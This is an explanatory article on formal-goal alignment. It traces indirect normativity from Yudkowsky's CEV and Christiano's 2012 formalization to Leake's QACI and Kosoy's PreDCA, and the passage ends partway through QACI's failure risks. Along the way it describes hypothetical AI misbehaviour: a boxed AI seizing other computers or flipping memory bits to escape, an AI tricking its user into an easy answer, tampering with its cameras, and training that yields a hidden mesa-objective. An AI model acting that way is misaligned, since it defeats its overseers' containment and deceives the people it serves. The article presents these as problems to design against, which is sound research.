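# Formal-goal alignment: QACI, PreDCA and the attempt to define human values in mathematics

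## Background: defining an AI's goal by pointing at human values

Formal-goal alignment is an approach to AI safety in which researchers try to write the goal of a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) as a complete mathematical expression, so that what counts as success doesn't depend on how the AI interprets words. Nobody knows how to write human values directly as an equation, so the expression points at a person and specifies a procedure for getting values out of that person. Two such proposals appeared in 2022. Tamsin Leake proposed QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), and Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The ideas behind them go back to a 2004 essay and a 2012 blog post.

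### Why not list the values?

The obvious way to give an AI good goals is to write out what people care about and have the AI maximize it, but this can fail when the written goal leaves out most of what they care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives two examples. An AI trained to make humans smile may end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI whose goal is a reward button, which users press when they are pleased, may fill the same space with ever-larger stored numbers that represent reward. Both AIs would be working correctly, since each found an easy way to increase what it was built to maximize.

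Even a long list of values can fail if it leaves one out. Suppose people care about twenty-one things and the list has twenty of them. A powerful enough AI will give up the twenty-first whenever doing so gets it a little more of the others, because its goal gives the twenty-first no weight. Completing the list is also hard. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, drew on thought experiments from moral philosophy and on research in moral psychology, motivation and neuroeconomics, and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended starting from ideal preference theories, which define the good as what people would prefer under better conditions than their actual ones.

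That recommendation is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying the AI's goal by a procedure that yields the right values instead of listing them. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page, such a procedure typically refers to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The advantage of this approach is that it tolerates errors. In the online exchange *What is paul-boxing?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that reading values from a rough description of a human mind works badly, because small errors in the description become errors in the values. But a rough description may be enough to identify the people, and the AI can then be instructed to do what they want and, when the time comes, to ask them.

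### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's essay was an early and informal attempt at such a procedure. It begins with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

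The case is easy because a Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who doesn't. It is much harder to say what Fred would put into the code of a friendly AI if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Slightly different histories would leave him with different answers.

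Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should begin by carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become, in one another's company, more like the people we would like to be. Knowing more would help someone who picks the wrong box when looking for a diamond. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. The condition about becoming better people applies to Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he had less hatred, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

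He introduced three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the extrapolated Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the Fred of today. People's volitions cohere where many of them agree strongly and without muddle, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Vetoes also count for more than requests. If our far-extrapolated selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow now, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer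 or shut itself down rather than guess.

All of this describes what a good extrapolation would be like, but Yudkowsky left open how the AI gets from Fred's brain to Fred's volition. The AI takes what it knows about Fred and does, in his words, "something complicated". He acknowledged this gap, pointing out that one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He expected programmers to teach the extrapolation to an AI that was already generally intelligent, and thought writing it as an ordinary program was hopeless.

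The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page also raises the worry that human values may not converge at all. It records that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it was published, because he had conflated a starting process for an AI with a picture of a nice world to live in. He kept the idea of a starting process. In June 2004 he wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the collective volition isn't an external target for an independent AI to satisfy, and that the volition might choose to rewrite the AI or replace it with something that isn't an AI. Leake's QACI allows the same kind of revision, since the person whose answers define the goal may answer with a better definition of it.

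### The vocabulary of the formal versions

The example of Fred's boxes introduces most of the terms used in the mathematical proposals. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Fred's assigns 1 to getting the diamond and 0 to getting an empty box. If he thinks the diamond is in box A with probability 0.7, then box A has an expected utility of 0.7 and box B has 0.3, so he takes A. His probabilities are mistaken but his utility function is right, so a helpful AI should adopt only the utility function.

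As Yudkowsky noted in the same message, the original mathematics went in the other direction, from decisions to wants. If a set of decisions obeys certain consistency axioms, some combination of probabilities and utilities summarizes it. PreDCA depends on an inference in the same direction. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), treats the consistency theorems as evidence for expected utility, not conclusive proof, and puts more weight on how much good theory people have built on it, such as game theory and control theory.

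A utility function may depend on things the agent never sees, such as how many people have malaria. It may also score actions instead of worlds. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, left open whether an AI that maximizes the expected score of its actions would be a satisfactory substitute for one that maximizes the expected value of the resulting world. This question matters for QACI because QACI ultimately defines an action-scoring function, which gives each possible output of the AI a score between 0 and 1.

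A policy is a rule that specifies an agent's next action for every possible history of observations. A simple example is "Take whichever box rattles, and box A if neither does."

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. A simplicity prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, usually by writing each hypothesis as a computer program and giving a program of *n* bits the weight 2^−*n*. Suppose a machine is about to print a row of digits, and there are only two hypotheses. In the first, a fair coin decides whether each digit is 0 or 1, and the program is 10 bits long. In the second, the digits alternate, starting with 0, and the program is 13 bits long. (The lengths are invented.) The second program is three bits longer, so its weight is 2³ = 8 times smaller, and the prior probabilities are 8/9 for the coin and 1/9 for alternation.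 Now the machine prints 0101, which has a probability of 1/16 under the coin hypothesis and 1 under alternation. The relative weights become 8 × 1/16 = 1/2 for the coin and 1 for alternation, so alternation now has a probability of 2/3. But when no evidence can separate two hypotheses, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, which will matter when an AI has to decide between rival accounts of who its user is.

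A result's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized model of intelligence, is an agent that starts with a simplicity prior over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with lower Kolmogorov complexity. It updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. No computer can run AIXI, but Kosoy uses it as a first approximation of an ideal agent and tries to fix its faults.

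A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B." In conversation we can leave vague what else would change along with Fred's knowledge, but a formal definition has to specify exactly what to change and what to hold constant. QACI changes a question that a person was asked, while PreDCA changes how an agent behaved to determine whether the AI would then have existed.

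Researchers divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that has good results when a very capable AI pursues it. The smiley faces are a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the AI to pursue the goal its designers chose. Training might produce a system that does well on the chosen goal in every test but actually pursues a different goal that happened to correlate with it. A perfect formula for human values would solve outer alignment but not inner alignment.

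### Christiano's 2012 formalization

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, posted on his blog Ordinary Ideas on 21 April 2012, Christiano (2012) offered a definition that Yudkowsky had left out. He proposed mathematically defining one particular human as something that turns inputs into outputs, then defining an imaginary setting in which this human can reflect for a very long time with the help of a powerful computer. The AI should maximize the utility function *U*, defined as whatever utility function the human eventually settles on.

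For the first step, Christiano imagined putting a person in a box, recording all inputs and outputs, and taking the simplest model that fits the record. The simplicity prior replaces a hand-written description of the person's brain, which nobody knows how to produce. In *What is paul-boxing?* he later called the box unnecessary and the modelling idea mostly superseded. He thought the second step, which he calls explicit extrapolation, was more important. It finds what a person would conclude by working out what that person actually does in a favourable environment. This removes the need for a theory of what it is to be "more the people we wished we were", because the person can work on that question during the deliberation, for centuries if necessary.

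Nobody could carry out this computation, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. The comparison is apt, but it makes *U* look somewhat easier to estimate than it is. The prime number theorem gives the number of primes to within about one part in 10^30 without any counting, whereas no similar theorem exists for what a philosopher would conclude after three hundred years in a simulated study. An AI would have to make informed guesses about what the person would decide, and the proposal depends on the hope that a superintelligence would guess well.

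Christiano didn't consider the goal an adequate solution to the control problem. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without caveats or restrictions wouldn't obviously end in disaster.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises several objections of uneven quality. One is that any mathematical model of a brain leaves things out, and each omission is a hidden moral decision. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but experiencing hunger also helps people learn to feel for others. In reply to a related worry, Christiano argued that the fragility of minds makes them easier to model accurately, because a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions and observation soon rules it out. This seems right for recorded behaviour, but it is less reassuring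 about the two-hundredth year of a deliberation, since no human has ever deliberated that long.

The objections about the set-up are harder to answer. Somebody has to choose the person, the surroundings and the length of the deliberation, and the choice of person alone would be extremely controversial. CEV avoids that controversy by consulting everyone, but it then needs everyone's wishes to cohere. If the result is sensitive to these choices, the deliberation may settle on a *U′* that only resembles the right *U*. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it, would then apply, because a world optimized as far as possible for *U′* could look nothing like one optimized for *U*.

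A year earlier, Christiano (2011) had described a further difficulty in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which concerns using Kolmogorov complexity to specify a human. If the universe is deterministic and its laws are short, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may be little more than a description of the universe, which reveals nothing about the person alone. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model of one brain. In both Leake's and Kosoy's proposals, the AI instead starts with hypotheses about the whole universe and must then find the relevant person, or that person's answers, inside it.

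### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

In the meantime, others, including June Ku with MetaEthical.AI, had tried to formally define idealized values. PreDCA, the theory behind it, QACI and the first revisions of both proposals all date from late 2021 to 2023.

- **Late 2021.** Kosoy, whose research aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, published infra-Bayesian physicalism with Alexander Appel, as AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, recounts. In this theory an agent holds beliefs about the physical world and about the outputs of programs, and doesn't treat its own viewpoint as special.
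- **2022.** Kosoy proposed PreDCA on the basis of that theory.
- **2022.** Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed QACI later in the year, with PreDCA as an acknowledged inspiration.
- **2023.** Leake announced Orthogonal, a non-profit research organization in Europe with QACI as its foremost agenda, and said that she expected significant progress within months to years. She also published a mathematical formalization of QACI that year.
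- **2023.** Kosoy renamed PreDCA Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where she described it as a hypothesized protocol for learning the user's values and acting on them.

QACI defines the AI's goal by the answers a person would have given if asked different questions. PreDCA has the AI identify its user among the agents in the physical world, infer the user's utility function from their policy, and serve it. Leake offered QACI as an alternative because she found it hard to predict whether Kosoy's mathematics would capture the part of a user's mind whose preferences we'd want an AI to follow. In QACI, the user can think about the question and write an answer, much as in Christiano's deliberation. Leake's first version assumed an AI that pursues the goal it is given, while Kosoy hoped that PreDCA would deal with inner alignment as well as outer.

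## The argument for writing the goal in mathematics

In 2023 Leake explained why Orthogonal was working on a formal goal instead of on the AI systems that companies were already building. Her plan has two parts. Researchers write a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and they design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. The plan needs four things to be true:

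1. There is an objective answer to whether maximizing a given formal goal, with unlimited capability, would turn out well.
2. Somebody can write a formal goal for which the answer is yes.
3. Somebody can build an AI that takes any formal goal as input and pursues it.
4. There is time to do both before somebody builds a superintelligence with a bad goal.

### Working backwards from survival

Leake calls her method backchaining. She starts with a story in which the world survives superintelligent AI, asks what must have happened just before, and works backwards until she reaches something researchers could start on now. The story only has to be remotely plausible. In hers, the first strong agent with a coherent goal has a good one. Somebody must therefore have had a good goal ready and built a kind of AI whose goal people can choose. She thinks researchers who skip this exercise lose a lot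 of time on questions like "what does GPT4 want?", which may have no place in any complete plan.

Leake rejects the idea of building an AI first and aligning it afterwards for the same reason. In her view, the language models of 2023 were strange systems to which the idea of a goal barely applied. Further work on them might well produce a strong agent, but without letting anyone choose its goal. She also argued that if a current system were powerful enough to save the world once aligned, it would have killed everybody before anyone could align it. Here she takes for granted that developers can't contain and correct a powerful system while they train it. Many researchers are trying to do this, though they may fail.

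### What a formal goal guarantees

Suppose the goal is to output a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051 itself. A weak program might try a few small numbers and stop, while a better one would find 83 or 97. Arithmetic determines what counts as success for both programs, regardless of their ability.

Suppose the goal is to make people happy, and the AI stores it as whatever pattern in its world model responds to happy people. Leake objects to such goals because an AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, changes as it learns. An AI that comes to describe the world in terms of particles or computations may have nothing that matches its old concept of a person, or several things that do, and nobody can predict which of those it would serve.

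A goal made entirely of mathematics has no such concepts to reinterpret. Leake tests such a goal by imagining giving it to an oracle with unlimited computing power. If the oracle would take desirable actions, she calls the goal "eventually aligned", meaning it is good from some level of capability upwards. A goal that points to concepts inside the AI is good up to some level and may fail when the AI next improves itself. With an eventually aligned goal, researchers still have to make sure that the AI is past the threshold when they launch it.

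The first premise is plausible, but the objective answer to whether maximizing a formal goal would turn out well can be no, as it is for the goal of filling space with smiley faces. An answer can also exist without anyone being able to find it, because nobody has the oracle.

Some people think unlimited capability is the wrong test. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* proposes the lower aims of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI systems and getting the main benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to disease. People might achieve both by controlling superintelligent systems and getting useful work out of them, even if the systems never shared human values. On this view, a goal that is safe to optimize without limit is unnecessarily ambitious.

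Leake believes that an AI has to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save the world, but she gave little argument for this. Kosoy supplied part of one in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. An AI that does nothing is safe, but it leaves other people free to build a dangerous one, so a solution has to include AIs strong enough to defend against dangerous AIs. This supports a need for high but not unlimited capability, with the level depending on how strong the attackers are and how long the defenders can keep control of their own systems.

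Another worry is that, whatever goal an AI starts with, selection might gradually favour the machines that are best at spreading, until the original goal no longer matters. Leake replied that an aligned AI with no serious rivals would notice this danger and choose a policy that avoids it. She compared the AI to herself, since she can see such an outcome coming and doesn't want it, so she would do something else. Her reply assumes that the AI can control what happens around it, so it doesn't answer someone who doubts that any agent could have that much control.

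### Trying the goal on a weak system

Researchers can't easily try out an eventually aligned goal, because it may be useless below its capability threshold. One reader of Leake's 2023 explanation of QACI argued that a good plan should let people increase the AI's capability gradually, and only as far as they need to end the danger. QACI didn't seem to him to allow this, because it demands so much that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work at all.

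QACI's scores depend on a long series of counterfactual answers. A weak AI can't usefully guess where that series ends, so its estimates of the scores are close to noise. If its output is bad, researchers can't tell whether the formula was wrong or the AI misjudged it, and they learn little from good output about what a much stronger AI would find.

Leake's group replied that its 2023 revision helps with this. QACI now scores actions instead of worlds, so a weaker system could output something modest, such as a textbook or readable advice on how to get through the dangerous period. People could read the textbook before acting on it, which is a safeguard. But the AI still has to estimate the textbook's score with the same formula, so the revision makes a weak system's mistakes less harmful without making it much more likely to succeed.

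The same reader suggested practising on an apparently easier goal, such as maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe. The group thought this would be harder, because it requires a definition of diamond that still works however the AI's understanding of physics changes, whereas QACI only has to locate certain pieces of data. If they are right, there is no obvious practice version of the goal. The AI itself could still practise on many other problems, starting with factoring, because it would accept any formal goal.

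### Whether anybody can write it

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI was an earlier attempt to write such a goal in full. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a goal function that assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The AI first finds, for each brain, the decision algorithm whose structure matches the brain's causal processes and which gives the shortest account of the brain's behaviour. Assuming a complete model skips a large part of the problem, since no AI will start with one.

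Leake and Persson's *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* presented a version that they believed had "most critical details filled in". This is good evidence that people can write this type of goal as mathematics, but weaker evidence that the goal is a good one, because a formula can be fully formal and still be wrong. A superintelligence would pursue a goal with a minus sign in place of a plus sign just as well as the intended one. Since nobody can run the formula, researchers have to read it and argue about what it would select, including in situations that none of them has thought of.

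Some readers had a more basic doubt about whether an AI could learn to be good from an equation. Their own moral judgements rest on a feel for particular cases, which they couldn't compress into one. Indirect normativity largely answers this, because the formula refers to a person who has that feel and leaves the judging to them. But the terms it uses to refer to that person must be exact. Researchers call a definition a true name if it captures a concept so well that even heavy optimization doesn't break it, and Orthogonal hoped to hire people to find more of them. PreDCA needs true names for causation and agency. QACI needs one for a piece of data in a physical world, and another for replacing that data with something else.

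### An AI that accepts any goal

Most of the difficulty may lie in the third premise. It describes an AI that takes a function for scoring actions and returns the output with the highest expected score it can find. No publicly known design does this for goals like QACI.

Ordinary training won't produce such an AI. Developers train a system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards those that scored well, but nobody can compute QACI's score for even one attempt. As with Christiano's *U*, the AI would have to make informed guesses about the score.

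Inner alignment remains a problem even when developers can compute a score. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the problem as the lack of any formal connection between the objective developers chose and the trained system's own objective (the mesa-objective). It recounts a conversation in which someone who hoped to shape mesa-objectives coarsely, for example towards cooperation or away from risk, was told that without a formal connection there is little or no guarantee of anything. An exact formula is of little use if developers can install it only through a process that lacks this connection.

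Leake had a reason for thinking that the task might be easier than it looks. She argued that everybody died in worlds where somebody built a strong agent with a bad goal. Survivors will therefore never have seen such an agent, so its absence is no evidence that one is hard to build. Some readers answered that ordinary history is enough to explain the absence, since researchers may have lacked the computing power and the ideas. Even if Leake is right, her argument only removes one reason for thinking the task is hard.

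Success would also be dangerous, because an AI that accepts any formal goal will accept a bad one. Leake expected that if somebody published a way to make AI pursue a coherent goal, everyone would die soon afterwards. Others replied that capability is what makes such an AI deadly. Somebody had already told a language-model agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it achieved nothing. Their reply seems right about weak systems, so researchers could safely test early versions, but it is less reassuring about a method that works better as computers improve. Researchers who share Leake's fear also have a reason to keep their progress secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how close anyone is. Kosoy, too, declined to speculate to Petillo about what would make AI more powerful.

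### Keeping the AI in its box

In Leake's design, the AI produces a single output and then halts. People run the output, which might be a computer command that builds a second, better AI. QACI scores only this output, not what the first AI does while working on it. More computing power would help the first AI find a better output, so it has a reason to take over other computers.

Leake therefore requires a strong box, in which the designers block every effect the AI could have on the world apart from its output. This includes attacks through hardware. On some memory chips, for example, a program can flip bits in one row by rapidly reading the neighbouring rows, and so change data it has no permission to touch.

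She accepted this requirement because it means the AI only has to try to find a high-scoring output, and doesn't have to care about its side effects. That gives the designers a clearer target, and perhaps an easier one. But the box has to hold against a system that may be far more capable than the people who built it. The oracle test doesn't help with this, because it covers only the AI's output, not the physical process of computing it.

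### Kosoy's case for a theory of agents

Leake wrote that formal-goal alignment isn't fundamentally about proving things, but Kosoy wants proofs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons for seeking a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

Her main comparison is with cryptography. With a theory, researchers could build models in which they prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least state a precise and well-supported conjecture. A proof reduces the question of safety to whether the model's assumptions hold in practice. They can fail, as when somebody using a secure protocol picks a birthday as a password, but this is still better than relying on a series of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption.

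Kosoy also argues that experiments aren't enough, because without a theory it is hard to be confident that a result will carry over to larger systems or new algorithms. And even when nobody calculates anything, a theory improves people's intuitions. For example, it is easier to think about engines if one knows what heat and entropy are.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes her approach as "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers state conditions that would make an AI safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them. Kosoy needs theorems about the AI that people actually build, but she doesn't need an AI that accepts every goal somebody could write down, which is what Leake's third premise requires.

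She gives another argument for why the theory should cover every important aspect of agency. An AI that lacks an aspect researchers don't understand is probably too weak to protect humanity. If the AI does have it, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably misaligned, because human values are a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make the designers miss. In the interview she supported the claim about misalignment with the example of evolution. Crude trial and error eventually produced the human brain, so enough blind search can produce capable agents, but nothing similar leads a blind search to human values.

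The example of engines gives some reason to doubt Kosoy's argument. People ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of heat, and they improved them by fixing what broke. That method works when people can survive failures and learn from them. The argument is therefore strongest if people could not recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure, and weaker if they can learn from smaller failures first.

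### Whether there is time

Leake expected readers to object that nobody could finish this work before somebody built a dangerous AI. She suggested that Orthogonal might ask the large AI companies to merge and help once it had designed an AI that would save the world, and that existing AI could do part of the design work. But she conceded most of the objection, writing that "we still mostly die". She didn't expect the plan to save more than half of possible futures, and perhaps not even a tenth. She claimed only that most of the futures that do get saved would be saved by this plan.

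This turns the fourth premise into a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that formal goals save 5% of futures and everything else saves 2%. Leake's claim is then true, and the plan deserves a lot of effort even though it usually fails. If everything else saves 30%, the claim is false, even though the plan still saves 5%. She gave no estimate for the alternatives, but she thought that publishing most work on the internals of current systems was harmful and that governance would gain a few years at most. She also feared that warnings about AI would impress governments and draw them into the race.

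Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but she found it much harder to predict whether the solution would arrive in time. Most of the work remained, and she thought more researchers would speed it up because they could work on many of the open problems in parallel. When Petillo interviewed her, she expected that AI would not pose an existential risk for multiple decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had supported her work, had by then turned to outreach and policy because it believed there was too little time for theory. Kosoy disagreed. She said that if policy succeeds in delaying dangerous AI, "it's only buying us time", and people will still need something to do with that time.

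By 2026 her estimate of multiple decades looked too long, but faster AI both weakens and supports the fourth premise. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported in June that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment theory group, had founded a non-profit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". The founders of Sequent, since renamed Resolution, also discussed whether automated research could make progress fast enough. The AI systems that shorten the time available can also prove theorems and look for counterexamples, and Kosoy's agenda has many open problems for them to work on. They may help less with the second premise, because a computer can check that a proof is valid but not that a definition of an agent, or of what somebody would have answered, is the one people meant.

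## The question-answer counterfactual proposal (QACI)

QACI, pronounced "quashy" according to Leake's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, defines an AI's goal by what a person would have written in a file. In an early illustration, Leake called this person Cindy. A program on Cindy's computer generates about a gigabyte of random data, called the question file, and shows it to her. She thinks about it for a fixed time, then saves an answer file. Leake's first version gave Cindy a day, but Leake's 2023 explanation suggested about a week. The AI is started only after she saves the answer file.

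In the real week, the question file contains noise, so there is nothing to answer. The two files matter because they mark where in the world a question goes in and an answer comes out. The formal goal depends on what Cindy would have saved in the answer file that week if the question file had contained a readable question instead. Everything else about Monday morning stays the same, including her memories and whatever is on her desk.

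Cindy has to know the scheme in advance. If she opens the file and sees noise, she is in the real week. If she sees a sentence, she can infer that she is in a counterfactual week and that her answer may decide what a superintelligence does. One worry is that she would go mad on learning that she exists only as a supposition in an AI's reasoning. Leake replied that some people, including herself, understand the situation well enough to act sensibly anyway. If Leake is right, the scheme can still work, but only with such a person in Cindy's role.

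### Three weeks that are the same week

Leake chose the first counterfactual question in advance. In the 2023 version it is "please return a good scoring function over actions", followed by enough zeros to make it as long as the original file. Suppose the AI could output only three things: a command that erases a disk, a textbook on AI safety, or a program for another, better AI. Cindy's function might give them the invented scores 0, 0.6 and 0.9, and the AI would then output the program. A real AI has far too many possible outputs to list, so Cindy needs a formula that covers all of them. She writes it in a formal language that the designers specified beforehand. Only the question is in English, and Cindy is the one who reads it, so the AI never has to interpret an English sentence.

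Nobody could write a good formula in a week. But Cindy may return any expression whose value is a scoring function, and the expression may contain another query. Write *Q*(*x*) for the value of her answer if the question file had contained *x*. A chain of three queries could go like this:

1. The file contains the original request. Cindy spends the week listing ways in which an output could be dangerous, and realizes that she doesn't know how to score a program too complicated for her to understand. She returns *Q*("Week 2 of 3. We need a scoring function. Here are my notes. Please work on complicated programs.").
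2. Cindy doesn't remember the first week, because for her it is Monday morning again and she has just opened the file. She reads the notes, corrects a mistake, and devises a test that a program must pass to get a high score. She returns *Q*("Week 3 of 3. Here are the corrected notes and the test. Please write the formula.").
3. Cindy turns the notes into a scoring function *f* and returns it.

The first answer takes its value from the second, and the second from the third, whose value is *f*, so the AI's goal is to find the output that *f* scores highest. Cindy has done three weeks of work, all in versions of the same calendar week. A chain of 52,000 queries would contain a thousand years of work. Leake described this as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, because it gives the user a "long reflection", an extended period of thinking about what is good before anyone acts on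 the conclusions.

QACI has an advantage over Christiano's 2012 construction, in which the simulated person might deliberate for centuries. Cindy is never more than a week older than a person who actually existed, although her notes can still be a thousand years old.

The expressions can also contain calculations too large for any computer. For example, Cindy could ask for a search through every proof of up to a million symbols, with the result written into the next question. The search has a definite result even though nobody can carry it out, so the next Cindy would find it in her file. Leake calls this access to a mathematical oracle. This access makes Cindy far more capable, but the AI then has to guess both the result of the search and how Cindy would react to it.

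Leake doesn't expect the AI to calculate any of this exactly. She compares its task to judging whether a particular boy is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Taken literally, the question involves the whole history of the universe up to that boy, but people can still make a sensible guess. She adds that an AI could ask people for help if it needed to. The first AI can't do that if it is sealed in a box, though a second AI that it designs may be able to. Guessing what the boy is thinking about is also much easier than predicting the end of a thousand-year chain.

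### Keeping the AI out of the conversation

One of Leake's readers called QACI a minor variation on HCH, Christiano's earlier idea in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. QACI closely resembles HCH, but it adds a definition that ties the person to a particular interval in the past.

This matters because an AI that asked Cindy what she wanted could trick her into giving an answer that was easy to satisfy. It can't trick her if her week ended before anybody switched it on. It also doesn't choose the questions, since the designers write the first one and Cindy writes the rest. The AI has to estimate what she would have answered, and a wrong estimate only makes it worse at finding a high-scoring output.

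The drawback is that the goal depends on the values Cindy had in that week, and people's values change. Leake thought this was mostly desirable. A reasonable person would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting on their values and philosophers can keep working out how to resolve conflicts, rather than one in which everybody has to watch the most popular television show of 2023 for ever. She would keep fixed only her views about how values should change, and most people want to keep some of those fixed. For instance, they don't want to become someone who wishes for everybody to suffer. The reply is convincing if Cindy is reasonable in this sense, but the AI will pursue her initial opinions just as precisely if she isn't.

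### Pointing at data

Leake's group preferred a goal about files to one about diamonds because a definition of diamond has to still apply if the AI revises its model of physics. It also has to specify whether impure or simulated diamonds count.

A file avoids most of this because a string of bits is the same whether a computer stores it as electric charge or as marks on a disk. It can also be practically unique. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266. If every atom carried its own random string of 300 bits, the chance that any of them matched a given string would be about one in 17 billion. Cindy's file has eight billion bits. Leake compared the file to an incantation that is unlikely to occur anywhere else. She wanted this kind of guarantee from information theory, which makes a coincidental match very unlikely but doesn't prevent deliberate forgery.

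If Cindy wanted diamonds, QACI would produce an AI that makes diamonds, and she would have to work out what counts as one. The same goes for happiness, freedom and everything else that people care about. Leake has moved the difficult work of defining these things from the designers, who have a few years, to Cindy, who may have thousands. The drawback, as Leake's group acknowledged, is that Cindy gets a great deal of power.

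### Why not infer what Cindy wants?

PreDCA needs no answers from its user, but it has to recognize the user as an agent. As Leake understood it, the AI searches the universe for a program that takes inputs and returns a policy, and applies several criteria to check that this program is the user. Leake wondered whether something else might meet the criteria, such as a nearby fly or the process of evolution. A file is less abstract than an agent, and she thought it would be easier to be sure that the AI had found the right file.

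Because Cindy writes an answer, QACI also doesn't have to separate her wants from her mistakes. Suppose she smokes every day but wishes she didn't. An AI that infers her utility function from her behaviour needs a theory to decide whether to serve the habit or the wish. In QACI, she can write that she would like to stop. But this works only for wants she can notice and eventually put into a formula, while PreDCA might in principle detect some that she could never express.

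Leake also had a practical reason. She doubted that Kosoy's agenda would succeed in time, and she wanted a "minimum viable world-saving machine", good enough that launching it would be better than not launching it, rather than a whole theory of intelligence. That is a lower standard than Kosoy's, and it leaves more to judgement, since somebody has to decide when the machine is good enough. She kept two ideas from PreDCA: describing the universe from the outside and finding the AI's place in it, and serving the user as they were before the AI existed. The proposals can also be combined. In 2022 Leake suggested that Cindy's final answer might be a much improved version of PreDCA.

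### One action, with a score

In *one shot AI delegating embedded agency and decision theory*, Leake argued that an AI that acts only once can do anything that one that keeps observing and acting can, because its single output can be the code for a second AI. She therefore came to see QACI as a way to get an aligned AI started rather than something an AI consults for each decision, which had been one option in her first version.

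The single output is meant to make the first AI easier to build. An AI that acts continuously has to reason about a world that contains it, a problem known as embedded agency. For example, if its goal is for its observations to look like a nice world, it may tamper with its cameras. The first AI in QACI only has to find a string with a high score. If the best string is a program that will run in the world, the AI will still have to understand embedded agency, but as part of its task, so the designers don't have to solve the problem first.

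An AI that chooses actions by the value of the resulting world needs a decision theory, a rule for evaluating its options. If the goal instead scores actions directly, Cindy can also decide which decision theory the scores should reflect. She may have trouble choosing exact scores, though, since it isn't obvious whether a textbook deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Leake's earlier *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggested showing her two actions at a time, once in each order, and asking which is better. If she picks the same one both times, her preference is probably real.

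The sketch also limits how large a score can be. Suppose 99 correctly located answers give an action a score of 0.8, while one garbled answer gives it a million. The average would be about 10,000, almost all of it from the garbled answer. With a maximum score of 1, the average would be 0.802.

One reader of the 2023 explanation asked whether the AI could look for an output that was good enough instead of the best one, in case the best one saved the world in a way that nobody had foreseen or liked. Cindy could arrange this herself by giving every adequate output a score of 1. She would still have to define "adequate", and the AI could choose the strangest output that met her definition.

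### Accidents, threats and other AIs

A truck might hit Cindy before she saves her answer, or she might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and save gibberish. Such accidents are rare in any one week, but the risk grows with the length of the chain. If each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure, and a chain of 52,000 has a chance of over 99%.

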